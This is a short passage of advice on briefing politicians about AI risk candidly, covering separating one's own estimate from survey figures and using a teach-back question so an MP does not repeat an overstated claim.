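A briefer with strong opinions can be candid and accurate if he keeps his own estimate separate from other people's. He might say, "I think this is more likely than not, but most of the security practitioners in one survey put it below 1%." A reader of Soares's essay noticed that its examples of courageous statements all use "I" to give the speaker's own view, which leaves the listener free to disagree.

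Before leaving, the adviser could ask the MP how they would describe the meeting to a colleague. Doctors use a similar technique, called teach-back, when they ask patients to explain their treatment in their own words. If the MP answers that experts expect AI to kill everyone, the adviser can still correct the misunderstanding. The corrected version will probably be duller and harder to remember, but accuracy matters because the MP may repeat it to people who have no other source on the subject.
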